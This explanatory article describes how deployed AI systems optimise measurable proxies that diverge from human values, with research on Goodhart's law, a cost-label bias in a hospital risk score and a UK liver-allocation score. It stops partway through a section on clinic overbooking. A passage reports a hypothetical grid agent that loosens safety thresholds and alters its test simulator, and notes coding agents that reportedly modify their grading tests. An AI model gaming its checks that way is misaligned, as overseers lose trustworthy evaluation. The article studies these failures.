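# When AI systems in healthcare, banking, traffic and logistics optimise for something other than human values

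## What does it mean for a working AI system to diverge from human values?

Hospitals, insurers, banks, city traffic departments and delivery companies use AI systems to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who make them. Developers build such a system to predict, maximise or minimise a quantity that a computer can calculate from data, such as the number of loans that default, the minutes that cars spend at a red light or the cost of a delivery round. This quantity is the system's *optimisation target*. A working system diverges from human values when it performs well on its target but damages something that people care about, such as a patient's health or a warehouse worker's back.

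Researchers commonly describe the *value alignment problem* as the challenge of getting AI systems to act in accordance with human intentions or values. Much of the early debate concerned hypothetical, highly capable machines. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argued that the problem already arises in ordinary systems, and that nobody can say whether a system is aligned without saying for whom. The *operator* is the organisation that deploys a system and acts on its output, such as a hospital or a bank. The *affected people* are those on whom the decision falls, whether or not they are the operator's customers. For example, signal timing determines how long pedestrians wait at a crossing, even though they are not customers.

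### The systems and how widely organisations use them

A risk score estimates how likely an event is for one person, such as missing a loan payment or being admitted to hospital, and the operator treats people differently depending on their score. Schedulers and route optimisers take a list of jobs, vehicles and working hours and search for the cheapest plan. Learning controllers act repeatedly and adjust to the results. For example, one that runs traffic lights tries different timings and shifts towards those that score well. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can extract facts from a medical record or draft a summary for a human reviewer.

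Health insurers have described some of their systems to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body through which US state regulators set common standards. In the association's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, one company reports that its models predict which members will attempt suicide, have uncontrolled diabetes or suffer from loneliness, and that care managers then contact those at high risk. Another lists a tool that scans medical records to check whether a patient meets the clinical criteria for a treatment.

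Of the 93 companies in that survey, 78 (84%) said they used AI or machine learning. Sixteen states ran the survey, which covered mostly large insurers, between November 2024 and January 2025 (NAIC, 2025). The 84% needs careful reading because NAIC counted generalized linear models, a statistical method that actuaries used long before anyone called it AI. According to NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025), the regulators' surveys of car and home insurers did not count these models.

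Using AI somewhere in the business is also very different from letting it make decisions. Insurers often require *prior authorisation*, meaning that they must agree to a treatment before they will pay for it. Among the 76 companies that sell policies to individuals, NAIC found 52 that used AI to review these requests for approval, planned to, or were exploring it, and 29 of them had it in production. For denials, the numbers were 9 and 4. The report's summary states that 12% of companies "use" AI for denials, but this counts all 9, and only about 5% had such a tool in production. The figure of 29 is also uncertain, because a company-wide tally in the same report lists only 18 insurers with any prior-authorisation AI in production.

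The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, asked British firms similar questions for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of 196 respondents, 86% reported using AI, compared with 75% in 2024. The mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed between the two years, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), and the results describe the participants rather than the whole sector. Most of this AI is not directly involved in final decisions about customers. About 31% of deployments are in operations and IT, according to *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a digest by the law firm Lewis Silkin. Only 2% of respondents had deployed AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) with broad autonomy. Neither the American nor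 the British survey covers traffic or logistics.

### From a goal to an action

Suppose the insurer with the care managers wants to help members with diabetes before the illness puts them in hospital. The details of this example are invented. No database records which members need help, so the team needs a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for something that matters but is hard to measure. It chooses a blood-sugar reading above a set limit in the coming year.

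For past members the team can look up whether this happened. It writes down 1 for a high reading and 0 for none. This recorded outcome is the *label*, which the model learns to reproduce. Training means adjusting the model $f$ until its predictions miss the labels by as little as possible on average, that is, until

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

is as small as the developers can make it. Here $x_i$ is what the insurer knew about member $i$ at the start of the year, $y_i$ is that member's label, and $L$ is a penalty that grows with the size of the miss. The goal of keeping people out of hospital appears nowhere in the expression. It enters only through the choice of $y$.

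The trained model gives every current member a score between 0 and 1. If the care managers can make 500 calls a month, the insurer sets the *cut-off* so that about 500 members score above it, and they call those members. The cut-off therefore depends on the staffing budget and has no medical meaning.

This process can go wrong at several points. A member who never sees a doctor has no high reading on file, so his label is 0, the same as a healthy member's, and an accurate model will give people like him a low score. Calls to the members at highest risk may also be wasted, because they may already have a specialist, and a call could do more for someone in the middle of the list. One insurer told NAIC that its algorithms help predict which customers stand to benefit from a particular intervention. Predicting that instead of the likelihood of falling ill would produce a different list of names.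 The developers of one widely used American hospital algorithm chose next year's medical costs as the label, which would produce yet another list.

Learning controllers do without labels. Their developers write a *reward function*, a formula that scores each action and so defines what the controller learns to do. For a set of traffic lights it might be

$$r_t = -\sum_{v} w_v(t),$$

where $w_v(t)$ is the time that vehicle $v$ spent waiting during interval $t$. The controller shifts towards timings that bring the highest total reward, and because the sum runs over vehicles only, another minute for a pedestrian at the kerb costs it nothing. A route optimiser has a similar formula, usually written by hand, in which the weights on distance, driver hours and late parcels fix how much of one the company will trade for another.

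A language model's target is harder to identify. The developer trained the model to continue text and to give answers that human raters liked, and the operator then adds its own instructions. Much also depends on how the operator judges the tool once it is in use. An insurer that counts minutes saved per case will end up with a different assistant for its reviewers than an insurer that counts overlooked diagnoses.

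LaCroix finds proxies at every stage of development, not just training. The task stands in for a real-world problem, the formula for the true objective, and the test data for real conditions of use. Designers tend to choose proxies that are easy to measure, and a model cannot distinguish a proxy from the thing it approximates.

### Wrong target, conflict of interest and plain error

When a system produces a bad result, three explanations are worth keeping apart.

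- A *plain error* is a case in which the system fails at its own target. For example, a bank's model rates a reliable borrower as likely to default because the credit file contains a stranger's debts. The test question is: do the predictions or plans come out right by the system's own measure, on cases it has not met before?
- A *wrong target* is a case in which the system does what its developers built it to do, but the target misses what the operator meant. The diabetes model that passes over members without blood tests is one. The test question is: if the system hit its target perfectly, would the operator be satisfied?
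- A *conflict of interest* is a case in which the target serves the operator's aim, and that aim runs against the affected people. A warehouse scheduler might raise output exactly as the company wished, by setting a pace that injures the staff. The test question is: if the operator got just what it wanted, would the affected people still have reason to object?

The distinction matters because each problem needs a different remedy. Cleaner data and a better model will fix a plain error. If the target is wrong, the developers have to change the label or the reward, and improving the model without doing so can make matters worse because it will predict the wrong thing more precisely. The operator has its own reason to make that change, since the system was not doing what it intended. In a conflict of interest, the operator has no such reason and can reject a new label, so the pressure has to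 come from outside, through law, contracts, bargaining or a right of appeal.

Real cases often combine different kinds of divergence. LaCroix gives the example of predictive policing, where software forecasts crime to direct patrols. The intended goal is less crime, but the models learn from arrest records, which measure police activity better than they measure crime. More patrols in a district produce more arrests there, and those arrests go into the data for the next model. This is a *feedback loop*, in which a system's decisions shape the data later used to judge or retrain it. Here the models have the wrong target. But the district's residents also have the least power to correct the models, and better data would not settle whether the police give their interests any weight.

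Whether a case involves a wrong target or a conflict of interest depends on what the operator intended, and outsiders seldom have good evidence of that. The operator may not even have chosen the target. Lewis Silkin reports that outside suppliers provide 53% of the systems that British financial firms rate as highly material. A supplier may have set the target years before the sale. A wrong target can also become a conflict of interest over time, as when an insurer discovers that its model overlooks sick members, notices that this saves money and leaves the model unchanged.

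### Whose values count

In the diabetes calls example, the insurer wants fewer hospital bills. Some members want help, and others want the insurer to leave them alone. A nurse would probably start with the sickest, including those who are expensive to treat and unlikely to improve. The law may, for instance, forbid the insurer from treating people worse because of their race. A call list could meet the insurer's goal completely and still conflict with the members' wishes, the nurse's priorities and the law.

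Law and professional practice can require an operator to follow values it did not choose. British financial firms must meet the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires them to deliver good outcomes for consumers. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA holds firms to this duty when an AI system does the work, and considers it good practice to test outcomes across customer groups, including vulnerable customers. In medicine, the standard is clinical judgement. At least one insurer assured the NAIC that its staff have the final say in every clinical matter that would deny or reduce a service to a member, but that assurance does not show how often staff overrule the system.

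LaCroix organises these questions with a model from economics, in which a *principal* hands a task to an *agent* who may have other aims or know things the principal does not. He treats the AI system as the agent. Unlike an employee, it has no interests of its own, so he looks for the source of misalignment along three axes. The objectives axis covers formulas that fail to capture the goal, which is the wrong target described above. The principals axis covers cases where several people have a stake and want different things, including conflicts of interest. The information axis covers cases where people cannot see or verify what the system does.

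LaCroix treats poor information as an independent source of misalignment, able to cause failures even when the objective is perfect. This seems to conflate two problems. If an opaque system's outputs are in fact good, the people around it lack only the assurance that they are. Bad outputs come from an error, a wrong target or a conflict, and the opacity explains why nobody has caught it.

LaCroix's more important claim is that a system can be well aligned with one principal and misaligned with another. There is often no single set of human values for it to match. If "human values" means what everybody values, the set shrinks with each person added until it is effectively empty. Any values that remain are as general as justice or welfare, and too coarse to serve as an operational objective. LaCroix concludes that alignment is a matter of governance, and that the sensible question is whether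 a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs.

The lack of a universal set of values arguably matters more in some cases than in others. People who disagree about values in general often agree about a particular case. In the diabetes example, nobody gains from overlooking a sick member who will soon need an ambulance, because the insurer pays more, the member suffers and the nurse has failed at her job. The lack of universal values hardly matters for wrong targets of that kind, but it matters a great deal when people's interests conflict, as they do over the pace of work in a warehouse or the price of a loan.

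Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling proposed in 2025 that people who disagree about values might still agree on a fair procedure for choosing an AI system's target. LaCroix accepts that this can reduce conflict over who has authority, but replies that the target may still be a poor proxy, that people may still be unable to check the system, and that those with more power and expertise will have more influence in any real procedure. Although his reply shows that a fair procedure is not enough by itself, it leaves open how much such a procedure would help in a sector where the people affected now have no say.

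LaCroix also holds that nobody can measure the degree of misalignment for sufficiently complex objectives, even in principle, because a reliable measure of the gap between proxy and goal would itself give developers a better proxy, which they lack. However, a measurement can be too slow or too expensive to train a model on and still be good enough to check one. Although the insurer cannot examine every member, it could send nurses to test a random sample of 300, including low scorers, and count the sick people the model had missed. Such a check is an *audit*, a structured comparison of a system's decisions with evidence that the system does not produce. Somebody still has to choose what the nurses test for, and the insurer and its members might choose differently.

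## Why does optimising a measured target damage what it leaves out?

Staff hours, money, road space and green time at a junction are limited, so an organisation often has to give up some of one thing to get more of another. If a system's target includes what the organisation gains but not what it gives up, every such trade scores as an improvement.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this idea mathematically. A person cares about $L$ attributes of the world. For a service that recommends videos, these might be advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The person's utility $U$ rises with every attribute. So does a function $C$, which measures the resources a state of the world uses up, and only states with $C \le 0$ are possible. The person can change the world only through a machine.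 The machine receives a proxy for $U$ that includes only some of the $L$ attributes, and it keeps changing the world in whatever way raises the proxy.

If the machine eventually settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy has fallen to its lowest possible value. If one had not, the machine could reduce it slightly further and use the freed resources to improve an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy again, so the machine would not yet have settled. The lowest possible value may still be tolerable, and how much the person loses depends on the shape of $U$.

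### A worked example

Suppose the insurer's care team from the diabetes example has 100 staff hours a week. It spends $x$ hours on phone calls, which the target counts, and $y$ hours on home visits, which it does not. Members benefit from both, but each extra hour of the same activity helps less than the one before. One formula with this property is

$$U = \sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}, \qquad x + y = 100.$$

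An even split gives 14.1, while maximising calls alone gives 10, a loss of 29%. If the formula is $\ln x + \ln y$ instead, the loss has no limit, because $\ln y$ goes to negative infinity as $y$ approaches zero.

| Hours on calls | Hours on visits | Benefit, $\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y}$ | Benefit, $\ln x+\ln y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
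| 99.99 | 0.01 | 10.1 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | falls without limit |

A team that starts with 10 hours of calls helps its members by moving the first 40 hours of other work to calls. Anyone who checks the results during that time will see calls and benefit rise together. Past 50 hours, calls keep rising but benefit falls, and past 90 hours the members are worse off than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in their video example when the proxy included two of the four attributes. Utility rose, levelled off and then dropped, and every choice of two attributes ended in a loss.

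Which formula is more realistic depends on what the target omits. The loss from ignoring punctuality is probably capped, because a parcel company can make up for some late deliveries with lower prices, but no saving elsewhere makes up for a driver getting no sleep.

### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level. One condition is that every large change to the world, in any direction, must end in a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Another is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do serious damage. The square-root example does not meet the second condition, because visits cannot fall below zero hours and the loss of utility at zero hours is limited.

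Diminishing returns are the usual reason why large changes turn out badly. The paper defines the *sensitivity* of an attribute as

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

which is the benefit from a little more of attribute $i$ per unit of resources spent on it. If sensitivity shrinks towards zero as each attribute grows, the condition on large changes holds, provided that benefits and costs simply add up across attributes and that no attribute ever becomes almost free. In the square-root example, the sensitivity of calls is $1/(2\sqrt{x})$. At 10 hours of calls, another hour adds about 0.16, and taking it from the 90 hours of visits costs about 0.05. At 50 hours each, the gain and the cost are equal.

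The theorem also assumes that the machine never stops optimising and that nobody changes the proxy. The model includes only one person, since Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell left combining several people's preferences to later work. It therefore describes cases where someone chose the wrong target better than it describes conflicts of interest, where the loss falls on somebody other than the person who chose the target.

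### The remedies in the model

One remedy is to forbid the machine from changing anything the proxy omits. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. But the care team already uses every hour, so holding visits at 90 hours leaves calls at 10 and nothing improves. The rule helps more when some staff are idle or can move hours between several activities within the target. It also requires a list of everything worth protecting, which the person was already unable to write. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the rule would be hard to implement.

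Another is to revise the proxy often. At regular intervals, the person checks the state of the world and puts the attributes with the highest current sensitivity into the proxy. The care team would count calls until it reached 50 hours and then stop. This guarantees improvement only if the machine changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts, and never wastes resources, meaning that it cuts an omitted attribute only to raise one in the proxy. If the machine might be wasteful, switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee.

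Combining the two gives the strongest result, a process that converges on the best possible state. At each step, the person lets the machine trade the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive and holds everything else fixed. However, revising the proxy requires knowing how much each omitted attribute is currently worth, and an insurer that has never measured the benefit of home visits does not know this.

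### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described a related problem in 1975, writing about British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Marilyn Strathern put the idea, now known as *Goodhart's law*, more simply in 1997, writing that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that people had been grouping under this name.

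*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise and affects every inexact measure. If a score equals the true quantity plus random error, the highest scorers tend to have both a high true value and an error that raised their score. Suppose a hospital scores patients for need, need and error both follow a normal distribution, and the two vary equally. Patients who score 10 points above average will be only 5 points above average in need, on average. The hospital still does better by choosing high scorers than by choosing at random, so the result is a smaller benefit than the scores suggest, not harm.

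In *extremal* Goodhart, the measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not outside it. A wind gauge may track storm damage well until the wind exceeds the gauge's design limit, and then read too low. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change can be abrupt. The care team's hours are a mild case, since calls are a good guide to benefit only in the first half of the range.

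*Causal* Goodhart occurs when acting on a relationship changes it. A company might use a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. If it builds enough of them in one place, they slow the wind, and the model no longer applies there. This can happen even if the company understood the original relationship perfectly.

*Adversarial* Goodhart occurs only when other people with their own aims are involved. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives the example of French-colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats so they would breed and supply more tails.

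The variants matter in practice because they need different corrections. More data reduces the noise in a hospital's score but doesn't stop rat catchers from exploiting a bounty. If applicants have learned to game a credit score, a bank that retrains its model on the same kind of data will soon face the same problem.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

A target can also go wrong by including too much. Developers often reward intermediate steps because a system learns faster with frequent feedback. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) proved that even slightly confusing such steps with the final goal can produce the worst possible result in a very simple setting.

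The setting has three states. In the common state, the agent receives no reward and usually has to wait a long time before it can leave. It then moves to an intermediate state, where it receives a reward of −1 per step. The next state is the goal, which gives a large reward $M$ and sends the agent back to the common state. The agent can choose to stay in either of the first two states.

If $M = 100$ and there is a 1% chance of leaving the common state at each step, an agent that keeps moving earns about 0.97 per step on average. If the developer then gives the intermediate state a reward of 5, because reaching it is progress, an agent that keeps moving earns about 1.03 per step under this flawed reward, while one that stays in the intermediate state earns 5. The agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is $-1$ per step, the lowest possible in this setting.

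In the theorem, the flawed reward is a mixture of the true reward and the long-run value of being in each state. For any fixed share of long-run value, however small, the agent gets stuck in the intermediate state if $M is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough. A smaller share needs a more extreme setting to do the same damage. Whether the error is "slight" depends on the comparison, because a reward of 5 is small next to 100 but is a large error for a state whose true reward is $-1$.

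Marklund and colleagues say that the theorem covers only this toy example, but they expect similar trouble wherever the final goal is rare and a less valuable intermediate state is easy to repeat. Earlier experiments with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* provide some evidence. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there when it needed to go on and fetch a key. Marklund and colleagues also give a hypothetical medical example, in which an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder might learn to reward short periods when a patient resists a compulsion, and then repeat these indefinitely without ever building up to a cure. They add that a well-intentioned provider would notice and fix this fault, but another intermediate goal might then cause the same problem.

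Even a careful developer can introduce this confusion, because many systems learn their reward from human choices between examples of behaviour, and people choose partly by what they expect to happen next. For example, someone who dislikes vegetables may still pick them over ice cream to be healthy. Marklund and colleagues showed that when people compare single steps this way, a standard learning method recovers the expected future value instead of the reward, even with unlimited data.

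### What a stronger optimiser does

A more capable system might be expected to do more damage with a flawed target. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built four simulated environments with flawed rewards and varied the agents' abilities by changing the size of their neural networks, the precision of their actions, the noise in their observations and the length of their training. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one.

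In one task, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true aim was a short average journey time, but the agent was rewarded for high average speed. Agents with small networks let the car merge, while those with larger networks stopped it on the slip road, which kept the more numerous cars on the motorway from slowing down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the stopped car made no progress.

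Of the nine flawed rewards in the study, five led to a fall in true reward as agents became more capable. In four cases the fall was sudden, so tests on a weaker agent would have given little warning. The other flawed rewards produced no such fall, so optimising the wrong thing does not always backfire. The agents were small and ran in simulators, so the proportion is weak evidence of how often deployed systems go wrong.

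In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the effect of optimising a measure depends heavily on how often the gap between the measure and the goal takes extreme values. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Long-tailed gaps, where very large errors are rare but not negligible, make the strong form more likely. A search through enough options will eventually find one that scores well mainly because of a huge error.

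Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine an extremely capable agent that manages an electricity grid's software and has a target of fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator that tests its work. An incompetent agent could not have done either. The paper compares this with recent reports of coding agents that modify the tests used to grade them.

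Their main theorem puts a lower bound on how much a designer would have to tell such an agent about the true goal to keep it safe. In outline,

$$\text{information needed} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p} \times D,$$

where $p$ is the best average chance of bringing about any one particular outcome and $D$ grows as safe outcomes become rarer. When any given outcome is hard to achieve, the designer has to identify a great many safe ones in case most turn out to be impossible. With $p$ at one in a million, the requirement is a million times $D$.

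The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. Human preferences are much more regular, since somebody who objects to a blackout on Monday will object to one on Tuesday. A second version of the theorem allows groups of outcomes to share the same value, and the paper argues that the requirement would remain enormous. That argument assumes that the outcomes in each group are equally achievable, so the bound may well overstate the difficulty for real targets.

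The same paper proves a more encouraging result, called Goldilocks' Law. If the agent can depart only so far from a harmless starting behaviour, optimising a target that contains very little information can still improve on that behaviour. Developers impose such limits when they stop training early or penalise a model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. The theorem shows that a suitable target and limit exist, but not where to set the limit.

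### When an incomplete target does no harm

An incomplete target is harmless when the target and the omitted value rise and fall together over the range that the system uses. If the care team overshoots and spends 60 hours on calls, the loss is too small to notice, because the benefit under the square-root formula is 14.07 against a best possible 14.14.

Whether a measured target and what it leaves out improve together depends partly on how much waste there is to remove. A route optimiser that eliminates a pointless detour saves fuel and gets the driver home sooner. Many organisations have plenty of similar waste, and a system may improve its target for years before it runs out. Further savings then have to come from something people want to keep, such as the driver's lunch break.

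The damage also depends on how much the system is free to do. A risk score that ranks patients for 500 phone calls cannot tamper with a simulator, however accurate it becomes. It can still direct the calls to the wrong people, but the harm is limited to what 500 calls could have achieved. A controller that sets every traffic light in a city has many more ways to trade one person's time for another's. Laws and staffing rules can limit what any system can do. If the care team must keep at least 30 hours for visits, maximising calls leaves a benefit of 13.8, which is above the initial 12.6.

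A strong correlation between the measured target and the intended goal in past data is weaker evidence than it looks, because the data cover only the range of choices people made before the system was introduced. The correlation can also hide groups for whom the measure fails, such as the insurer's members who never see a doctor, and it may not hold once hospitals, borrowers or drivers learn what the system rewards.

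How often an operator reviews its target also matters. An operator that does so every month can correct an overshoot that would do serious damage over five years, but only if it measures more than the target itself. Each extra hour of calling adds one call, both before and after the fiftieth hour, so the care team can find the turning point only by also measuring what the visits achieve.

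## How have hospital and transplant algorithms passed over patients in need?

Many American hospitals and insurers run *care-management programmes* for patients with complicated illnesses. Patients who join get dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. These programmes are expensive, so operators use risk scores to decide which patients to offer them to. By industry estimates, such scores cover about 200 million people in the United States each year.

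In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a study of one of the most widely used scores. The team had the model's inputs, label and predictions, along with data on the patients' later health. Outside researchers can rarely examine a commercial algorithm in such detail.

### A score that predicted costs

The data came from a large academic hospital and covered insured primary care patients between 2013 and 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%. For other patients above the 55th percentile, it sent their doctors background information and asked them to consider enrolment.

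Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, so the score did not measure need equally well for both groups. At the 97th percentile, where automatic selection began, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and anaemia, and worse kidney function. Earlier medical research suggests that the gap in blood sugar alone corresponds to a 30% difference in death rates.

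To estimate how much this affected selection, the researchers ran a simulation. They repeatedly replaced a White patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This happened because the vendor had trained the model to predict a patient's total medical costs in the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims. The vendor had deliberately left race out of the inputs. The model predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of \$35,541 a year and White patients \$34,059.

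However, caring for Black patients cost \$1,801 a year less than caring for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to reach the same predicted cost. Black patients also had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two broad reasons for the lower spending on Black patients. Poorer patients find it harder to get care, even when insured, because of transport, work or childcare. Race can also affect care directly, through discrimination or mistrust. They cite an experiment in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

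This is *label choice bias*, the unequal treatment of groups that arises because the chosen label relates differently to the real outcome in each group. If $R$ is the risk score, $C$ is next year's cost and $H$ is the number of chronic illnesses, the study found that

$$E[C \mid R, \text{Black}] \approx E[C \mid R, \text{White}],$$

$$E[H \mid R, \text{Black}] > E[H \mid R, \text{White}],$$

where $E$ means the average. The first line would reassure anyone who tested the model only against its own label. Mhasawade, D’Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, warn that fitting a separate model for each racial group can even make things worse, because more accurate cost predictions reproduce the difference in spending more faithfully.

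### What happened when researchers changed the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest, among patients whose data was not used in training.

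| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models did reasonably well on all three outcomes, so a hospital could have defended any of them. But the Black share of the selected group nearly doubled between the first model and the last. Even with the last model, it was well below the 46.5% in the simulation, which used patients' actual health during the year. A model has to predict that health in advance, so 46.5% isn't a realistic estimate of what a better label would achieve.

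Doctors made the final decision about many patients and could have corrected the score, but they made little difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. If it had picked those with the most predicted illness within each band, the figure would have been 26.9%.

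After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the vendor, which repeated the test on 3.7 million insured patients across the country and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with equal scores. The researchers and the vendor then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

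The 84% figure describes scores in a dataset, and the study ended before the vendor released a new version. The researchers and the vendor were working together, unpaid, to include the change in a later release. The study does not show whether hospitals ever received the better score, or whether more Black patients got care as a result. It also did not name the vendor. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, eight large insurers and two major hospitals declined to comment on the results.

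The vendor's cooperation also does not show how many other companies kept training their algorithms to predict cost. This was the normal choice at the time, and public agencies and non-profit hospitals used similar models. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted costs, so a vendor that switched to predicting health would probably have done worse.

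The problem in this case was mainly a wrong target. The model's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs, but it predicted costs instead, and it did that well, so this was not a plain error. A conflict of interest is a weaker explanation. The programmes were also meant to save money, but they do so mostly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. An operator that cared only about savings would have had good reason to predict avoidable costs, which would also have selected more Black patients.

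### The five-year limit in Britain's liver score

Giving a donated liver to one patient means another has to wait. At the end of March 2025, 781 people were on the UK waiting list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the system. Since March 2018 it has used a formula called the *Transplant Benefit Score* to offer livers from brain-dead donors to named patients across the country. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists two expected results: more years of life from the available livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

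In outline, the score is

$$\text{TBS} = \int_0^5 S_{\text{with}}(t)\,dt \;-\; \int_0^5 S_{\text{without}}(t)\,dt,$$

where $S(t)$ is the patient's estimated chance of being alive after $t$ years, with or without this transplant. Each integral is the average number of years the patient would live out of the next five. The difference is the benefit, and anything that happens after five years counts for nothing.

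In an invented example, a 30-year-old would live 4.0 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.7 with one, so her score is 0.7. A 62-year-old would live 2.0 years without a transplant and 4.2 with one, so his score is 2.2 and he gets the liver. Over their whole lives, however, she might have gained 25 years and he 10. The score is a good measure of benefit within five years, but it can give a low rank to patients who would gain the most over a lifetime.

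This five-year limit is short compared with the average gain from a transplant, which NIHR Cambridge Biomedical Research Centre's *Patients better off accepting a ‘poorer quality’ liver* (2024) gives as 17 to 22 years. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations say that the designers chose five years because they lacked longer-term data, and that the limit underestimates the benefit for younger people. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts.

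The organisations also object to how the score uses age. They cite a 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues, which found that predicted benefit rises with age. Some older patients who were not ill enough to meet the minimum criteria for joining the list would score higher than many younger patients with severe disease. Extending the horizon from five years to twenty would probably reduce this problem, but it would not correct any survival estimates that are wrong for certain ages.

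Some evidence also supports the scheme. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* reported that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years, with no harm to survival after transplants. After the change, a larger share of livers went to older patients, and death rates evened out across the age range. Older patients needed livers too, and a system that gave their need too little weight would also have been unfair. But a two-year evaluation cannot detect the loss critics care most about, the years a younger patient would have lived in middle age.

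The score also leaves out quality of life. Because it is based only on survival, it gives little priority to someone who is suffering badly but unlikely to die soon. One patient told the charities that, during a two-year wait, constant itching from liver disease had made sleep almost impossible and a job impossible to hold down. Others reported suicidal thoughts. The charities want quality of life included, though they accept that it is hard to compare across diseases.

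NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022. It also adjusted the algorithm after monitoring revealed an unintended effect on patients with liver cancer. The charities asked in April 2025 whether that adjustment had worked. In September, PSC Support complained in its *Response to the NLOS Review* (2025) that other adjustments had been agreed but still not made after more than five years.

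That response was to a draft report from a formal review of the whole scheme. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe, a co-author of the 2024 study on age, would lead its implementation. The national score does not allocate livers from donors who died after their hearts stopped. PSC Support wants individual transplant centres to keep deciding who receives these livers while the redesign is pending. This gives patients with low scores another route to a transplant.

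The five-year limit is a wrong target because it omits most of the life-years the operator said it wanted. The wider dispute about age is partly about values. Two people could agree on every survival estimate and still disagree about whether to help the patient closest to death or the one with the most years to gain. The conflict is between the interests of patients waiting for the same liver. NHS Blood and Transplant gains nothing by favouring older patients, so it has no conflict of interest in the sense used here.

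### Overbooked appointments

Clinics lose money when patients miss appointments, so some book two people into the same slot. Machine learning can help them choose which patients to double-book by predicting who is unlikely to come. Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, studied what this does to waiting times. The scheduler in their study looks for the timetable that minimises a weighted sum,

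$$\sum_i W_i + aO + bI,$$

where $W_i$ is patient $i$'s waiting time, $O$ is the doctor's overtime, $I$ is the doctor's idle time, and $a$ and $b$ set how much the clinic cares about the last two.

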